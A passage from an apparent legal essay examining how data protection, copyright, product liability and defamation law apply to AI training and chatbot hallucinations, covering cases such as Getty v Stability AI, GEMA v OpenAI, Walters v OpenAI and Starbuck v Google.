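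The Council kept the GDPR's definition of personal data but added a rule on *pseudonymised* data, in which codes replace names. Such data would not count as personal for a recipient who cannot identify the people it describes. The GDPR might therefore not apply to a developer that bought coded records, though it would still apply to the supplier.

None of this is law yet. *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* (Rudl, 2026) reports that Germany, Austria and Estonia voted against the Council's position. In early October, *EU-Staaten entscheiden über Cookie-Banner, KI-Training und Co* (Ströbele Romero, 2026) described the camps in the European Parliament as still far apart. Parliament is expected to adopt its own position in February 2027, before negotiations between the institutions begin.

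### Public information in the United States

American privacy statutes mostly avoid the balancing test by excluding public information. The California Consumer Privacy Act does not treat information as personal if a business reasonably believes that the person lawfully made it available to the general public, or that it comes from widely distributed media. Virginia and most other states with general privacy laws have similar exemptions, partly because a ban on using public facts could violate the constitutional right to free speech. Meta could therefore train on most public posts by Americans without justifying it under these laws. The Illinois voiceprint suits do not face this obstacle because BIPA has no such exemption.

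California has nevertheless rejected Hamburg's theory. Since January 2025, its statute has stated that personal information can exist in an AI system capable of outputting it. But the exemption for public information removes much of the effect, because a model trained on public posts may contain nothing that the statute protects.

Three lawsuits over scraped text produced no ruling on whether scraping personal information for training violates privacy law. In June 2023, anonymous plaintiffs accused OpenAI and Microsoft in *P.M. v. OpenAI* of taking personal information from across the internet, but they withdrew the case that September. In May 2024, Judge Vince Chhabria dismissed a similar complaint against OpenAI because its roughly 200 pages were so full of policy grievances that he could hardly assess the legal claims. In a parallel case against Google, another judge also demanded a shorter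 complaint. The plaintiffs came back with only copyright claims, so only the claims of people who owned works went forward.

### A blog post about someone else's illness

Suppose a woman, A, reveals in a public blog post that her brother, B, has multiple sclerosis, without asking him. An AI company copies the post and trains a language model on it.

| Law | A in the EU | B in the EU | A in the US | B in the US |
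|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copyright | Possible if she reserved her rights | None | Probably fair use | None |
| Data protection | Objection and erasure for data about herself | The same for his health data, and perhaps compensation | Mostly exempt as public | Mostly exempt as public |
| Consumer law | Only as a customer | None | Only as a customer | None |
| Product liability | None | Only for a recognised injury | None | Very unlikely |

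EU copyright law allows companies to copy lawfully accessible works for text and data mining, the automated analysis of texts and images, unless the owner has reserved that right in a machine-readable form. *Robert Kneschke v LAION* (Technology's Legal Edge, 2025) describes how the Higher Regional Court of Hamburg applied the German version of this exception in December 2025 to a photograph that the organisation LAION had downloaded to compare with its caption. LAION was compiling a dataset for others, so the ruling does not settle whether the exception covers training a commercial model. If it does, A has a claim only if her website carried a machine-readable reservation.

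In the United States, the best-known payment for training material comes from *Bartz v. Anthropic*. Judge Alsup, who also decided the *Bright Data* case, ruled in June 2025 that training on books was fair use but that building a permanent library of pirated copies was not. Anthropic then agreed to pay $1.5 billion, or about $3,000 per book for some 480,000 books, before lawyers' fees. A book qualified only if Anthropic had downloaded it from one of two pirate libraries, it had an ISBN or Amazon number, and its owner had registered the copyright in time.

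A's blog post meets none of these conditions. If she had told the same story in a qualifying book, she and any publisher would have shared about $3,000, and B would have received nothing, even if every chapter was about his illness. To sue over the post, she would normally have to register it first. Without early registration, she would also have to prove an actual loss, which is hard for a text she gives away.

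B's best claim is under the GDPR, if the company falls within its territorial scope. His diagnosis is health data, and he did not make it public himself. In 2003 the Court of Justice ruled that a Swedish woman's mention of a colleague's injured foot on her website was health data, and that a public page is not a purely household matter. B may therefore also have a claim against A, subject to her freedom of expression. He can object to the company's use of his data, demand erasure and complain to a regulator, but under the Cologne ruling the special protection for his diagnosis begins only when he makes a request.

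To get compensation, B also has to show damage. In *Ansprüche bei Verarbeitung personenbezogener Daten durch Plattformen und Drittanbieter-Tools nach DSGVO* (OLG München, 2025), a December 2025 case about tracking tools, the Higher Regional Court of Munich considered €250 appropriate for loss of control over personal data. B might receive a similar sum. His data are more sensitive, but a court might doubt that training on one post caused him any loss of control that A had not already caused.

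In California, the exemption does not cover information that a person has restricted to a specific audience, and B could argue that he had told only his family. The company would reply that A's blog was open to everyone. Even if B were right, he would depend on the state's regulators, because individuals can sue under the statute only over certain data breaches. The federal health privacy statute applies to hospitals and insurers, not to bloggers or AI companies. B might sue A for publicising private facts, but training an AI model on those facts does not by itself publicise them.

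Consumer law could help A if the platform she posted on had misled her about training, and an association could sue on behalf of users, as one did in Cologne. B, however, had no dealings with the company. To claim under the EU's new product liability rules, he would need a medically recognised psychological injury, for example one caused by the chatbot revealing his diagnosis to his employer. American courts seldom allow a product liability claim for distress alone.

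B's quickest remedy is to ask A to delete the post. That may keep it out of the next model if nobody has copied it, but the company can keep using the model it has already trained.

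## A model trained abroad: Getty Images v. Stability AI

The GDPR covers some companies with no office in Europe, but copyright law has no comparable rule. Each country grants its own copyright, and its courts ask whether someone copied the work there. Treaties oblige countries to protect each other's authors, so the photographer in Cork who took Orla Tierney's portrait owns an Irish copyright, an American one and many others. If a Californian company copies the portrait onto servers in Oregon, it may infringe the American copyright but not the Irish one. *An end to the input-output dichotomy in AI copyright* (Guadamuz, 2026) likewise concludes that the law of the country of training applies under Rome II, the regulation that determines which country's law governs such disputes in the EU.

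An Irish court would therefore leave the photographer to rely on American law. He could sue in the United States without first registering the picture, because only American works must be registered before a suit. But he could not claim the fixed sums available to owners who registered early, and the company would argue fair use. He would be worse off if the company had trained its model in Singapore, whose copyright statute permits copying for computational data analysis, even by businesses. A company can thus influence which law applies by choosing where to train its model.

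### Why Getty dropped the training claim

Getty Images licenses photographs and videos to newspapers, advertisers and other customers. It sued Stability AI in the High Court in London over Stable Diffusion, a model that produces images from written descriptions. Mrs Justice Joanna Smith's judgment of 4 November 2025, *Getty Images (US) Inc & Ors v Stability AI Limited*, describes how such a model learns. Its parameters, or *weights*, start at random values. Training then adjusts them step by step using huge numbers of captioned images from the internet. Getty alleged that Stability had used millions of Getty pictures to train Stable Diffusion.

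Stability is an English company, but its liability for copying depends on where the copying happened. Shortly before closing arguments, Getty accepted that it had no evidence of training in the UK and withdrew its claim over the training. Its other claims went as follows.

| Claim | Outcome |
|---|---|
| Copying during training | Withdrawn for lack of evidence that it happened in the UK |
| Copying in the images produced | Withdrawn after Stability blocked the prompts behind Getty's examples |
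| Database right | Withdrawn, because it depended on the two claims above |
| Secondary copyright infringement | Dismissed |
| Trade marks | Succeeded for a few watermarks from older versions |
| Passing off (misleading customers about who is behind a product) | Not decided |

The case therefore did not settle whether Stability's training would have been lawful in Britain. Smith later had wording added to the court's order to make clear that she had not ruled on this question, according to Mondaq's *Getty granted permission to appeal secondary copyright infringement findings*. The University of London's *AI, Copyright and the Limits of UK Law* (2026) concludes that UK copyright law will not apply to AI companies that train abroad.

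### Importing an infringing copy

British law has a rule for goods copied abroad. Sections 22 and 23 of the Copyright, Designs and Patents Act 1988 forbid people to import an "infringing copy" for business, or to sell or distribute one, if they know or have reason to believe that it is one. Lawyers call this *secondary infringement*. Slaughter and May's *High Court grants Getty permission to appeal copyright aspects* explains that it is aimed at later dealings with infringing goods. Under section 27(3), an imported article is an infringing copy if making it in the UK would have infringed copyright. An importer of pirated books can therefore be liable even if the books were printed in another country.

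Getty applied the rule to Stable Diffusion, whose weights people in Britain could download. It argued that making those weights in Britain would have infringed copyright in the photographs, and that the model was therefore an infringing copy.

Stability answered that an "article" must be a physical object. Smith disagreed because the Act treats electronic storage of a work as copying, and it would be strange if an infringing file on a disc counted as an article but the same file in cloud storage did not. Latham & Watkins' *Getty Images v. Stability AI* notes that this reading appears to depart from EU copyright principles.

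Getty still lost, because Smith held that something is an infringing copy only if it has at some point been or contained a copy. Using infringing copies to make it is not enough. In a 2004 case about games consoles, a judge had treated a memory chip as an infringing copy during the moments when it held part of a game. Smith found that Stable Diffusion's model, by contrast, "has never consisted of or contained a copy" of Getty's works, as Sidley's *The UK's First Copyright vs. AI Decision* quotes her. Getty itself did not say that the model's weights stored any.

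Getty's reading has some support in the statute, since the test in section 27(3) is how an article was made, not what it contains. But this reading would affect much more than AI. If a programmer photocopied a textbook without permission while writing an accounting program, importing the program might become unlawful. Smith's reading avoids that result, but it also means the import rule gives little protection to someone whose work was used to train a model that does not contain it.

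### The watermarks

Getty puts a grey banner with the name Getty Images or iStock on the pictures on its website, and removes it once a customer buys a licence. Older versions of Stable Diffusion sometimes added a similar banner to the images they produced. A British user who received such an image saw the trade mark in Britain, so where Stability had trained the model did not matter to the trade mark claim.

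Getty succeeded only on versions 1 and 2 of the model, according to CMS's *Getty Images v Stability AI*. Its success covered isolated examples of the iStock watermark and, for version 2.1, the Getty Images watermark. Smith rejected the claims based on Getty's reputation and called her findings "extremely limited". *Major win for Stability AI in UK*, from ChatGPT Is Eating the World, explains that Getty had offered only images from its own investigation, none from ordinary users. Getty did establish that the company providing the model, not the user, is responsible for such watermarks. Lewis Silkin's *A mark of progress* (2025) reports a statement in which Getty stressed this point.

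None of this protects photographers as such. Thomas Barwick's company was one of the claimants, and he had about 35,000 photographs on Getty's websites, but the trade marks belong to the Getty group. A developer can also avoid the trade mark problem by filtering out watermarks and still use the pictures.

### The appeal and the American case

In December 2025 Smith allowed Getty to appeal on the meaning of "infringing copy", a point she thought had "potentially far-reaching ramifications for AI models" (Tobitt, 2025). She refused Stability permission to appeal on trade marks, so Stability would have to ask the Court of Appeal directly, according to the IPKat's *Permission to appeal granted in Getty Images v Stability copyright claim*. Pinsent Masons' *Why Getty's appeal won't address all UK AI copyright questions* announced the Court of Appeal hearing in 2026. The court does not appear to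 have given judgment yet.

A victory for Getty would matter most for models that people can download. If a company keeps its model on foreign servers and lets British customers use it only online, as is the case for most leading commercial chatbots, it is hard to say that anyone has imported an article.

Getty is also suing Stability in a federal court in Northern California, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Getty fails in the UK courts in its (secondary) copyright infringement claims*. Travers Smith's *A limited win for the AI industry* reports that Getty plans to rely there on findings from the English judgment, including that training on its works took place in the United States. The evidence of where training took place may therefore help Getty in California, even though it defeated the British claim.

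The Californian court will probably have to decide whether the training was fair use, and American judges have disagreed about that. *Governing Copyright Responsibly in the Era of Generative AI* (Kochetkov, 2026) contrasts the *Bartz* ruling, which accepted training on lawfully obtained books as fair use, with *Thomson Reuters v. Ross*, in which a Delaware judge rejected the defence. The judge found the use commercial and not transformative, and recognised a market for licensing training data. That reasoning favours Getty, which since 2023 has sold access to an image generator trained on its licensed library.

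### Song lyrics in a model: GEMA v. OpenAI

A week after the English judgment, a German court decided that a model can contain copies. GEMA, which licenses music for German songwriters and publishers, had sued OpenAI over the lyrics of nine authors. Aera's *AI Training Meets Copyright Law* (2026) reports that the Regional Court of Munich I found in GEMA's favour on 11 November 2025.

ChatGPT had returned the lyrics, largely word for word, in response to simple requests. The judges compared its answers with the lyrics in the training data and ruled out coincidence because the texts were too long and complex. They concluded that the models had memorised the lyrics and that a memorised text is a copy. OpenAI objected that its models store no texts, only what they have learned from the training data as a whole. The judges thought it enough that the lyrics were fixed in the models' parameters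 and that a user could make them readable again with a prompt.

OpenAI also relied on the exception for text and data mining. The court accepted that this exception can cover the copies a company makes to prepare and analyse its training material, but not lasting copies in the finished model. It also held OpenAI responsible for ChatGPT's answers, because the users' simple requests had not determined their content. The court rejected one of GEMA's claims, that ChatGPT had violated the authors' personality rights by attributing garbled versions of some lyrics to them. This claim is closer to the harms that copyright usually leaves out.

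The same court ruled for GEMA again on 31 July 2026, this time against Suno, an American company whose AI generates music. The case concerned six songs, including "Daddy Cool" and "Forever Young", and Suno had admitted using "Forever Young" during development. *KI-Urteil* (2026) reports that Suno may not copy the songs or train on them without permission, and must disclose its profits. *Klage der Gema* (Rath, 2026) says Suno has to pay damages, but according to *KI-Urteil* no final decision on payment had been made. Neither Munich judgment was final at that time, and the OpenAI case was under appeal.

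### Where the English and German rulings differ

Much of the difference comes from the evidence. GEMA showed that the models could reproduce particular lyrics. Getty conceded that Stable Diffusion stored no copies, and it had dropped its claim over the images the model produced, so Smith did not have to consider whether the model had memorised individual photographs. In 2023 researchers led by Nicholas Carlini showed that some versions had. They recovered near-identical copies of about a hundred training images from Stable Diffusion, after looking for the pictures most often duplicated in the training data.

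The two courts also applied different rules. GEMA relied on the general right to control copying, which EU law extends to copies made "by any means and in any form". Getty could no longer use the British equivalent after it withdrew its training claim, so it had to show that an imported article was itself an infringing copy.

The two courts do seem to disagree about what it means to store a work. Smith reasoned that the weights were the product of patterns the model had learned and contained no pictures. The Munich judges cared less about the form of the numbers than about whether someone could get the text back out. The German approach is more convincing for memorised works, because an MP3 file also consists of numbers that mean nothing to a human reader, yet nobody doubts that it contains a song.

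That argument covers only what a model has memorised. As with personal data, a model is more likely to memorise material that occurs often in its training data. The photographer who took Tierney's portrait probably could not show that any model contains it, even if a company used it in training.

For rightsholders who can show that a model contains their work, the Munich ruling makes the place of training less important. If a model contains the lyrics, a company may make a new copy whenever it installs the model on a German server, and may infringe copyright again when it shows the lyrics to German users. Under an advisory opinion for the EU's Court of Justice in a dispute over Anne Frank's manuscripts, publishing a work online can count as communicating it to the public in a country even if the website is not aimed at people there. The IPKat's *How Anne Frank will (also) have a say on copyright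 enforcement* suggests that this approach could make it easier to enforce copyright against models trained outside the EU if the Court adopted it.

### The first generative AI case at the EU's Court of Justice

The Court of Justice could settle the question for the whole Union, but it may not do so in its first case on generative AI. Like Company, which runs Hungarian news portals, accuses Google of training its Gemini models on the company's articles and repeating them in the chatbot's answers. Advocates General advise the Court before it rules. In *Opinion of Advocate General Szpunar*, delivered on 3 November 2026, Szpunar (2026) advised the Court not to answer the questions about training, because nothing showed that Google had used Like Company's articles to train them. He also argued that training is not an "online use" of a press publication, the only kind of use the press publishers'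 right covers.

Szpunar discussed training anyway, but warned that some of his views were provisional. According to Cornelißen's *EuGH-Gutachten* (2026), he considered training generally permitted under the text and data mining exception, as long as the company had lawful access to the works and did not collect them from obvious pirate sites. He was stricter about chatbots that retrieve news articles while answering a question. Such retrieval can infringe publishers' rights under certain conditions, according to the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Conclusiones del Abogado General ante el Tribunal de Justicia* (2026). The Court often follows such opinions but does not have to, and it has not yet ruled.

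He also remarked that AI's consequences are so wide that "intellectual property law can only address a small fraction" of them. This fairly describes copyright's limits but leaves open which law should deal with the rest.

### The AI Act's copyright duty

EU legislators tried to deal with training abroad through the AI Act of 2024. Article 53(1)(c) requires companies that offer general-purpose AI models in the Union to have a policy for complying with EU copyright law. The policy must include a way to identify and respect copyright owners' opt-outs from text and data mining. Under Article 53(1)(d), the companies must also publish a sufficiently detailed summary of their training content.

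Recital 106 adds that the copyright duty applies wherever the training takes place. MLex's *If EU copyright and AI rules conflict over territoriality* (2025) explains that the aim is to stop companies from gaining an advantage by training in countries with weaker rules.

A recital probably cannot achieve this. The Court of Justice has held that recitals have no binding force of their own and cannot justify departing from the articles, and Article 53 does not mention training abroad. *Copyright, the AI Act and Extraterritoriality* (Quintais, 2025) points out that training falls under the copyright law of the place where it happens. A company that copies a photograph in Oregon does not break EU copyright law, so it can argue that a policy of complying with that law need not cover the copying.

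The best reply is that Article 53 sets a condition for selling models in Europe without changing the territorial limits of copyright. The EU often regulates how foreign producers make the goods they sell there. For instance, it bars chocolate made with cocoa from recently cleared forest, even if the clearing was legal locally. A company in Oregon can respect an opt-out on an Irish website as easily as a company in Dublin can. On this reading, the recital only confirms what the article already allows. The reading seems reasonable, but no court appears to have ruled on it.

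Even then, the duty would do little for an individual copyright owner. The European Commission can fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, but the money does not go to the people whose works the company used. Kochetkov describes the duty to publish a summary as procedural, because it serves regulators more than authors, who cannot independently inspect the training data. He examined forty laws, rulings and policy documents from several jurisdictions and found none that gives authors a general right to acknowledgement when a company trains on their work.

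The photographer in Cork would also need a machine-readable opt-out. His portrait of Tierney is on the school's website, so he would have to persuade the school to add one.

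## False statements about real people: the Holmen and Walters cases

A chatbot can harm someone by making a plausible but false statement about them that nobody had published before. Engineers call such statements *hallucinations*. The person described often cannot trace them to any source, let alone to a copied photograph or recording.

### ChatGPT's answer about Arve Hjalmar Holmen

Arve Hjalmar Holmen, a Norwegian with no public role who had never been accused of a crime, asked ChatGPT who he was. The BBC's *Man files complaint after ChatGPT said he killed his children* quotes part of the answer, which described him as the father of two boys, aged 7 and 10, who had died in a pond near their home in Trondheim in December 2020. According to Fortune (2025), the answer also said that Holmen had murdered the boys, tried to kill his third son and received a 21-year prison sentence.

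Irish Legal News' *GDPR complaint after ChatGPT accuses man of murdering children* reports that ChatGPT's story about Holmen correctly gave the number and sex of his children and his home town. A neighbour who recognised these details would have had more reason to believe the rest.

noyb complained on Holmen's behalf to Datatilsynet, the data protection authority of Norway, which is outside the EU but applies the GDPR. In the complaint, dated 20 March 2025, noyb (2025) accused OpenAI of breaking the accuracy rule in Article 5(1)(d). It wanted the authority to fine the company and order it to remove the false output and improve the model.

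The GDPR has one clear advantage for Holmen, which is that it doesn't require anyone else to have read the answer. Defamation law would, and as far as anyone knows, he was the only person who read it.

Datatilsynet does not appear to have announced a decision, and another authority may decide the case instead. OpenAI names its Irish subsidiary as the provider of ChatGPT in Europe, which normally makes the Irish Data Protection Commission the lead regulator. An earlier noyb complaint about ChatGPT, filed in Austria in April 2024, went to the Irish regulator for that reason. noyb therefore directed Holmen's complaint against the American company, arguing that this company makes the real decisions about ChatGPT.

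### Correcting an invented fact

Article 5(1)(d) of the GDPR obliges a controller to take "every reasonable step" to erase or correct inaccurate personal data without delay, and Article 16 gives people a right to correction. These rules work well for a hospital database, where a clerk can find the wrong entry and change it, but a language model may have no such entry. The false story about the murder of Holmen's sons probably appeared in no document about him, and ChatGPT may have composed it from patterns in reports of other crimes.

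OpenAI told the Austrian complainant, a public figure whose date of birth ChatGPT kept getting wrong, that it could not correct the date. It could block answers to certain prompts, such as those containing his name, but that would also suppress everything else about him. In late 2024, users noticed that ChatGPT broke off whenever it was about to print certain names, including that of Brian Hood, an Australian mayor who had threatened to sue after ChatGPT described him as a convicted criminal. Such a filter also blocks answers about other people with the same name, and it works only in products where the company has installed it.

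By the time noyb filed Holmen's complaint, ChatGPT could search the web and no longer called him a murderer. noyb objected that the false information might still be inside the model. That objection fails if, as the Hamburg authority argued, models contain no personal data. It could succeed on the European Data Protection Board's view, but Holmen would need evidence that the model had retained something about him. The correct details about his family are better evidence of that than the false murder claims, which the model may have generated only when answering.

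OpenAI could also argue that accuracy depends on purpose, since the rule requires accuracy "having regard to the purposes for which they are processed". ChatGPT generates plausible text, and the company warns users to check it. A task force of European data protection authorities considered this argument in May 2024 and concluded that warnings help but do not satisfy the accuracy rule, noting that users are likely to take the answers as factual. But the rule requires reasonable steps, and if no developer can yet prevent hallucinations, a regulator might accept filters and web search as enough. Holmen could then lose even though the murder story was entirely false.

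### Why Mark Walters lost

Mark Walters hosts American radio programmes about gun rights. In May 2023 a journalist, Frederick Riehl, asked ChatGPT about a lawsuit by the Second Amendment Foundation, a gun rights group. ChatGPT correctly summarised passages he pasted into the chat. When he supplied a link instead, it first replied that it could not open links, then produced a summary that, as quoted in the ABA Journal, accused Walters of "defrauding and embezzling funds" from the foundation. Riehl asked for the legal complaint itself. According to Law360's *Amicus Warns Against Immunity, Lays Out Path Forward In ChatGPT Defamation Case*, ChatGPT then generated an entire document with a wrong case number.

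Walters had no part in the real lawsuit. Riehl, who sat on the foundation's board, worked out within about 90 minutes that the accusation was false, and he never published it.

Walters sued OpenAI in a Georgia state court that June. OpenAI argued, among other things, that a chatbot's output is not a publication, but the court refused to dismiss the case and gave no explanation, according to the law firm Haynes Boone. After the two sides exchanged evidence, Judge Tracie Cason ruled for OpenAI on 19 May 2025 without a trial. She gave three reasons, any one of which would have been enough.

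One reason was that ChatGPT had not communicated a fact. Defamation requires a statement that a reasonable reader would take as factual, and Cason considered how a reader in Riehl's position would take the output. Riehl had seen ChatGPT invent things before, had received repeated warnings and knew that its training data ended before the foundation sued. The American Enterprise Institute (AEI), a think tank, points out that OpenAI's terms also told users not to rely on the output "as a sole source of truth".

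Walters had anticipated this. In a court filing quoted in Law360's *Talk Show Host Says OpenAI Can't Duck Ga. Defamation Suit* (2025), he compared OpenAI to a "neighborhood gossip" who adds that the story may not be true. The comparison is a good one, since a newspaper that printed an invented crime could hardly escape liability with a general warning on its front page. But Cason relied on what Riehl knew as well as on the warnings. OpenAI would face a harder case if the user had never seen a hallucination and had no other documents to check. *ChatGPT Defeats Defamation Lawsuit Over Hallucination* (2025), a law professor's commentary published on Eric Goldman's blog, observes that nearly every lawsuit of this sort would fail if warnings alone were enough.

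Cason also found no fault. American defamation law requires a plaintiff to show at least that the publisher was negligent, meaning less careful than a reasonable publisher would have been. Walters offered no evidence of what a reasonable publisher would have done. He argued that OpenAI was negligent to release ChatGPT at all, knowing that it would make mistakes. Cason answered that this would make OpenAI liable for every error however careful it was, which is strict liability, not negligence.

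As a public figure, Walters also had to prove *actual malice*, which means that the defendant knew the statement was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was. The US Supreme Court laid down this rule in 1964 to protect free speech. OpenAI's expert testified that the company's work against hallucinations was "industry-leading", and Walters did not rebut him. According to Eric Goldman's blog, an awkward consequence is that the largest developer more or less sets the standard by which courts judge it.

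Her remaining reason was the lack of damage. Walters admitted under questioning that the output had not harmed him, according to the law firm Loeb & Loeb (2025). He could not get punitive damages because he had never asked OpenAI for a retraction. American law sometimes presumes damage to reputation, but if the statement involves a matter of public concern, the plaintiff must first prove actual malice.

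Walters had a weak case on any view, because the accusation had only one reader, who did not believe it. The reasoning on fault is more troubling for other people. No employee of OpenAI wrote or read the sentence about Walters before it reached Riehl, so nobody there could have known it was false. The fault test was designed for editors and reporters, and it is hard for plaintiffs to meet when a program writes new text for each reader.

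### Misinformed users and defective information

Consumer law protects Riehl more readily than Walters. If OpenAI had exaggerated ChatGPT's reliability, a customer who paid for a subscription might have been the victim of a misleading practice. Walters, the person described in the answer, bought nothing. A public authority can look beyond harm to customers, and in July 2023 the Federal Trade Commission demanded records from OpenAI about complaints that ChatGPT had made false or disparaging statements about real people. The Commission does not appear to have published any finding on those complaints.

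Claims under European product liability law face a different obstacle. Under recital 13 of the 2024 directive, information is not a product, and liability should not extend to the content of digital files, such as e-books. The EU's Court of Justice had reached a similar result under the older directive in *Krone* (C-65/20) in June 2021. An Austrian newspaper had recommended grated horseradish for joint pain and told readers to leave it on for two to five hours instead of minutes. A reader followed the advice and suffered a toxic skin reaction. The Court held that the printed paper was a product but the advice was a service, so the bad advice did not make the paper defective.

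It is unclear whether the product liability directive would treat ChatGPT's false statements as a product defect or as information. The directive treats software as a product, and a tendency to invent crimes looks like a defect in how the software works, whereas the newspaper in *Krone* had only printed an author's mistake. But the sentence about Holmen is information, and it could do harm only by being read. The argument that the software is defective seems stronger because no separate author supplied the content, though the Court of Justice does not appear to have settled the point. Holmen would gain little from winning that argument, since the directive's list of compensable losses does not include damage to reputation.

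### Section 230 and a chatbot's own words

American internet companies have a further defence that could end a case before a court considers fault or damage. Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act of 1996 bars treating an online service as the publisher or speaker of information provided by "another information content provider". If a Facebook user posts a lie about Walters, Walters can sue the user but not Facebook. The statute defines a content provider as anyone responsible "in whole or in part" for creating or developing the information, so a company can lose the protection if it contributes to what makes the information unlawful.

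A chatbot's developer could argue that the material came from others, because millions of strangers wrote the training data and the user wrote the prompt. It could cite *O'Kroley v. Fastcase* (2016), in which a Google search preview ran two unrelated court cases together and seemed to connect Colin O'Kroley with indecency with a child. A federal appeals court held that Section 230 protected Google because the words came from somebody else's website and Google had only shortened them.

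No website contained ChatGPT's accusation against Walters, and Riehl's prompts did not suggest it, so the words could not have come from another provider. At a Supreme Court hearing in 2023, Justice Neil Gorsuch remarked that AI that generates poetry or polemics goes beyond selecting other people's content and is not protected. Two of Section 230's original sponsors, Ron Wyden and Chris Cox, have also said that it does not cover generative AI. These views do not bind courts, but they fit the wording of the statute better than the developers' argument does. Section 230 may still apply when a chatbot accurately quotes a false newspaper article.

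OpenAI did not raise Section 230 when it asked the Georgia court to dismiss Walters's case, and Google did not raise it against Robby Starbuck, whose lawsuit is described below. Whether Section 230 applies therefore remains undecided in both cases.

### Lost contracts and ignored warnings

Later American plaintiffs have brought better evidence than Walters. Wolf River Electric, a solar contractor in Minnesota, noticed in late 2024 that customers were cancelling. According to PPC Land, a marketing news site, former customers said they had read on Google that the state's attorney general had sued the company over deceptive sales practices. The attorney general had never sued the company. The claim came from AI Overviews, the summaries Google places above its search results.

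Wolf River sued Google in March 2025. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Google Missed Key Deadline in Suit Alleging Google's AI Libeled Business* (2026), a post on a law professors' blog, reports that one cancelled contract was worth $150,000. The company estimated its 2024 losses at $24.7 million and later its total damages at $110 million to $210 million. Those estimates may not survive a trial, but a cancelled contract is a kind of loss that Walters did not have. According to the post, Wolf River is also not a public figure, in which case it would probably have to prove only negligence.

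In January 2026 a federal judge sent the case back to a Minnesota state court because Google had missed the 30-day deadline for moving it to federal court. No court appears to have decided yet whether Google is liable.

Starbuck, a conservative activist, sued Meta in 2025 over a chatbot's false statement that he had taken part in the attack on the US Capitol on 6 January 2021. Meta settled that August and took him on as an adviser on political bias in its AI. He sued Google that October, and on 24 July 2026 Judge Meghan Adams of the Delaware Superior Court refused to dismiss the case (*Starbuck v. Google LLC*, 2026).

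Starbuck lists 22 statements that he says Google's AI produced between 14 August and 17 October 2025. They include accusations of rape, a criminal record and a shooting. Google does not contend that any of them are true. He had complained publicly about Google's chatbot since 2023 and wrote to the company on 31 July and 12 August 2025, before the first of the 22 statements.

Those letters may solve the problem that defeated Walters, because Google's staff could have known about a falsehood that its AI kept repeating after a complaint, even if they could not have known about it before the AI first produced it. Starbuck must still prove that the people responsible for the output acted with actual malice. Google objected that its legal department, not its engineers, had received the letters. Adams replied that managing an AI system is a team effort and that the lawyers might be among those responsible.

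Adams also declined to follow *Walters*, because Cason had ruled on evidence and Adams had only a complaint. Delaware law does not require a reader to have believed the statement. Google wanted the court to rely on its disclaimers, but Adams could not tell which warnings Google had shown to whom, so she left that issue for later.

The ruling shows how low the threshold is at this stage. Starbuck says Google's AI generated an admission that it had shown false statements about him to 2,843,917 users. Google replied that he could hardly call the AI a habitual liar and then rely on its output. Adams thought the figure could possibly be right. The figure is probably another hallucination, since chatbots do not normally have access to records of other people's conversations. Starbuck will have to identify people who actually read the statements. So far he can point to his children, some colleagues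 and two strangers who approached him. According to Claims Journal's *Google Ordered to Defend Conservative Activist Starbuck's AI Defamation Suit* (2026), Adams called Starbuck's theory that Google had deliberately built a bias against him into the AI "sensational" but would not rule it out before seeing evidence.

Some cases never reach these questions. Jeffery Battle, an aerospace educator, sued Microsoft in 2023 because its Bing search engine had confused him with Jeffrey Battle, who had pleaded guilty to a terrorism offence. In 2024 a federal judge sent the dispute to private arbitration, as Microsoft's terms of service required. Someone who uses a chatbot to check what it says about them may therefore give up the right to a public trial.

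### German orders without proof of fault

German courts have acted faster, partly because plaintiffs there asked for orders to stop the false statements rather than for money. heise online's *LG Hamburg* reports that on 23 September 2025 the Regional Court of Hamburg ordered xAI to stop its chatbot Grok from falsely claiming that Campact, a campaign organisation, receives taxpayers' money. Grok had made the claim in a public post on X, so Campact could easily prove that others could see it. Hogan Lovells' *Campact v. XAI (Regional Court Hamburg)* explains that the court accepted jurisdiction because the post was in German, addressed German users and concerned a German association.

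LG München I (2026), the Munich court that had ruled for GEMA over song lyrics, explained the reasoning more fully on 28 May 2026. When someone typed a local publisher's name into Google, the search box suggested adding the German word for "scam". The AI Overview then described the publisher as known for dubious practices, outlined its supposed tricks and advised readers what to do. Google's AI had apparently confused the publisher with other companies. One of the sources it cited, an article on a law firm's website, did not mention the publisher.

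The publisher could not use the GDPR, which protects only natural persons, and the AI Act allowed it only to complain to a regulator. It relied on the German civil code, which lets a person or company demand an end to an infringement of their rights without proving fault. Vetrugno (2026) explains in *A German Ruling on AI Overviews* that German law distinguishes direct from indirect responsibility for such an infringement. Search engines have normally been only indirectly responsible for what they find, and have had to act once someone reported an obvious violation.

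The Munich judges held Google directly responsible because the overview evaluated other people's pages and added claims that none of them contained. Google alone controlled the algorithms behind it. The judges pointed out that treating the overview as an ordinary search result would leave a gap in the publisher's legal protection. The publisher could not sue the linked websites, because they had never made the accusation, and Google would have to act only if the falsehood was obvious.

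Google replied that users know they must check AI answers and can follow the links. The judges compared the overview to a newspaper's front page, which many people read without turning to the article inside. A publisher is liable for a false headline even if the article corrects it. The judges added that the overview itself gave no hint that it might be unreliable. A chatbot with prominent warnings could therefore still try the defence that succeeded in Georgia.

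The order is provisional, and Google announced an appeal, according to Security Management. It forbids only particular statements, although a model may generate similar ones in new words. SKW Schwarz's *KI Flash* (2026) reports that the judges saw this risk and therefore refused to consider the matter closed when the original text disappeared. Google faces a fine of up to €250,000 for each violation.

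Four days later, a Berlin court ruled for Google in a trademark dispute over AI Overviews that recommended cheap alternatives to branded perfumes. SKW Schwarz finds the two rulings compatible because the Berlin overview closely followed the linked pages and users would not have taken it for Google's own advertising.

### Who can use defamation law

Defamation law and related personality rights now cover some of the harms that the other laws miss, more effectively in Germany than in the United States. Claims under them do not depend on where a company trained its model, the issue that defeated Getty's copyright claim in London. The Munich court applied German law because the harm took effect in Germany. No US court appears to have awarded damages for a chatbot's false statement so far. Plaintiffs there have the best prospects if they lost identifiable business or can show that the company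 ignored a warning.

Orla Tierney would have trouble with either kind of proof. Suppose a head teacher asks a chatbot about her before a job interview, and it replies that her last school dismissed her for endangering pupils. Irish defamation law would not require her to prove a financial loss. But she may never hear of the answer, because the conversation was private and the head teacher may invite someone else instead. By contrast, Wolf River's customers told the company why they had cancelled, and Riehl contacted the foundation about Walters. If Tierney asks the chatbot herself, it may give a different answer.

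If the chatbot merely reports that she had a different cancer, she will probably have to rely on the GDPR's accuracy rule instead, and she will face the same uncertainty about correction as Holmen.

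## Sexual images of real people made with Grok

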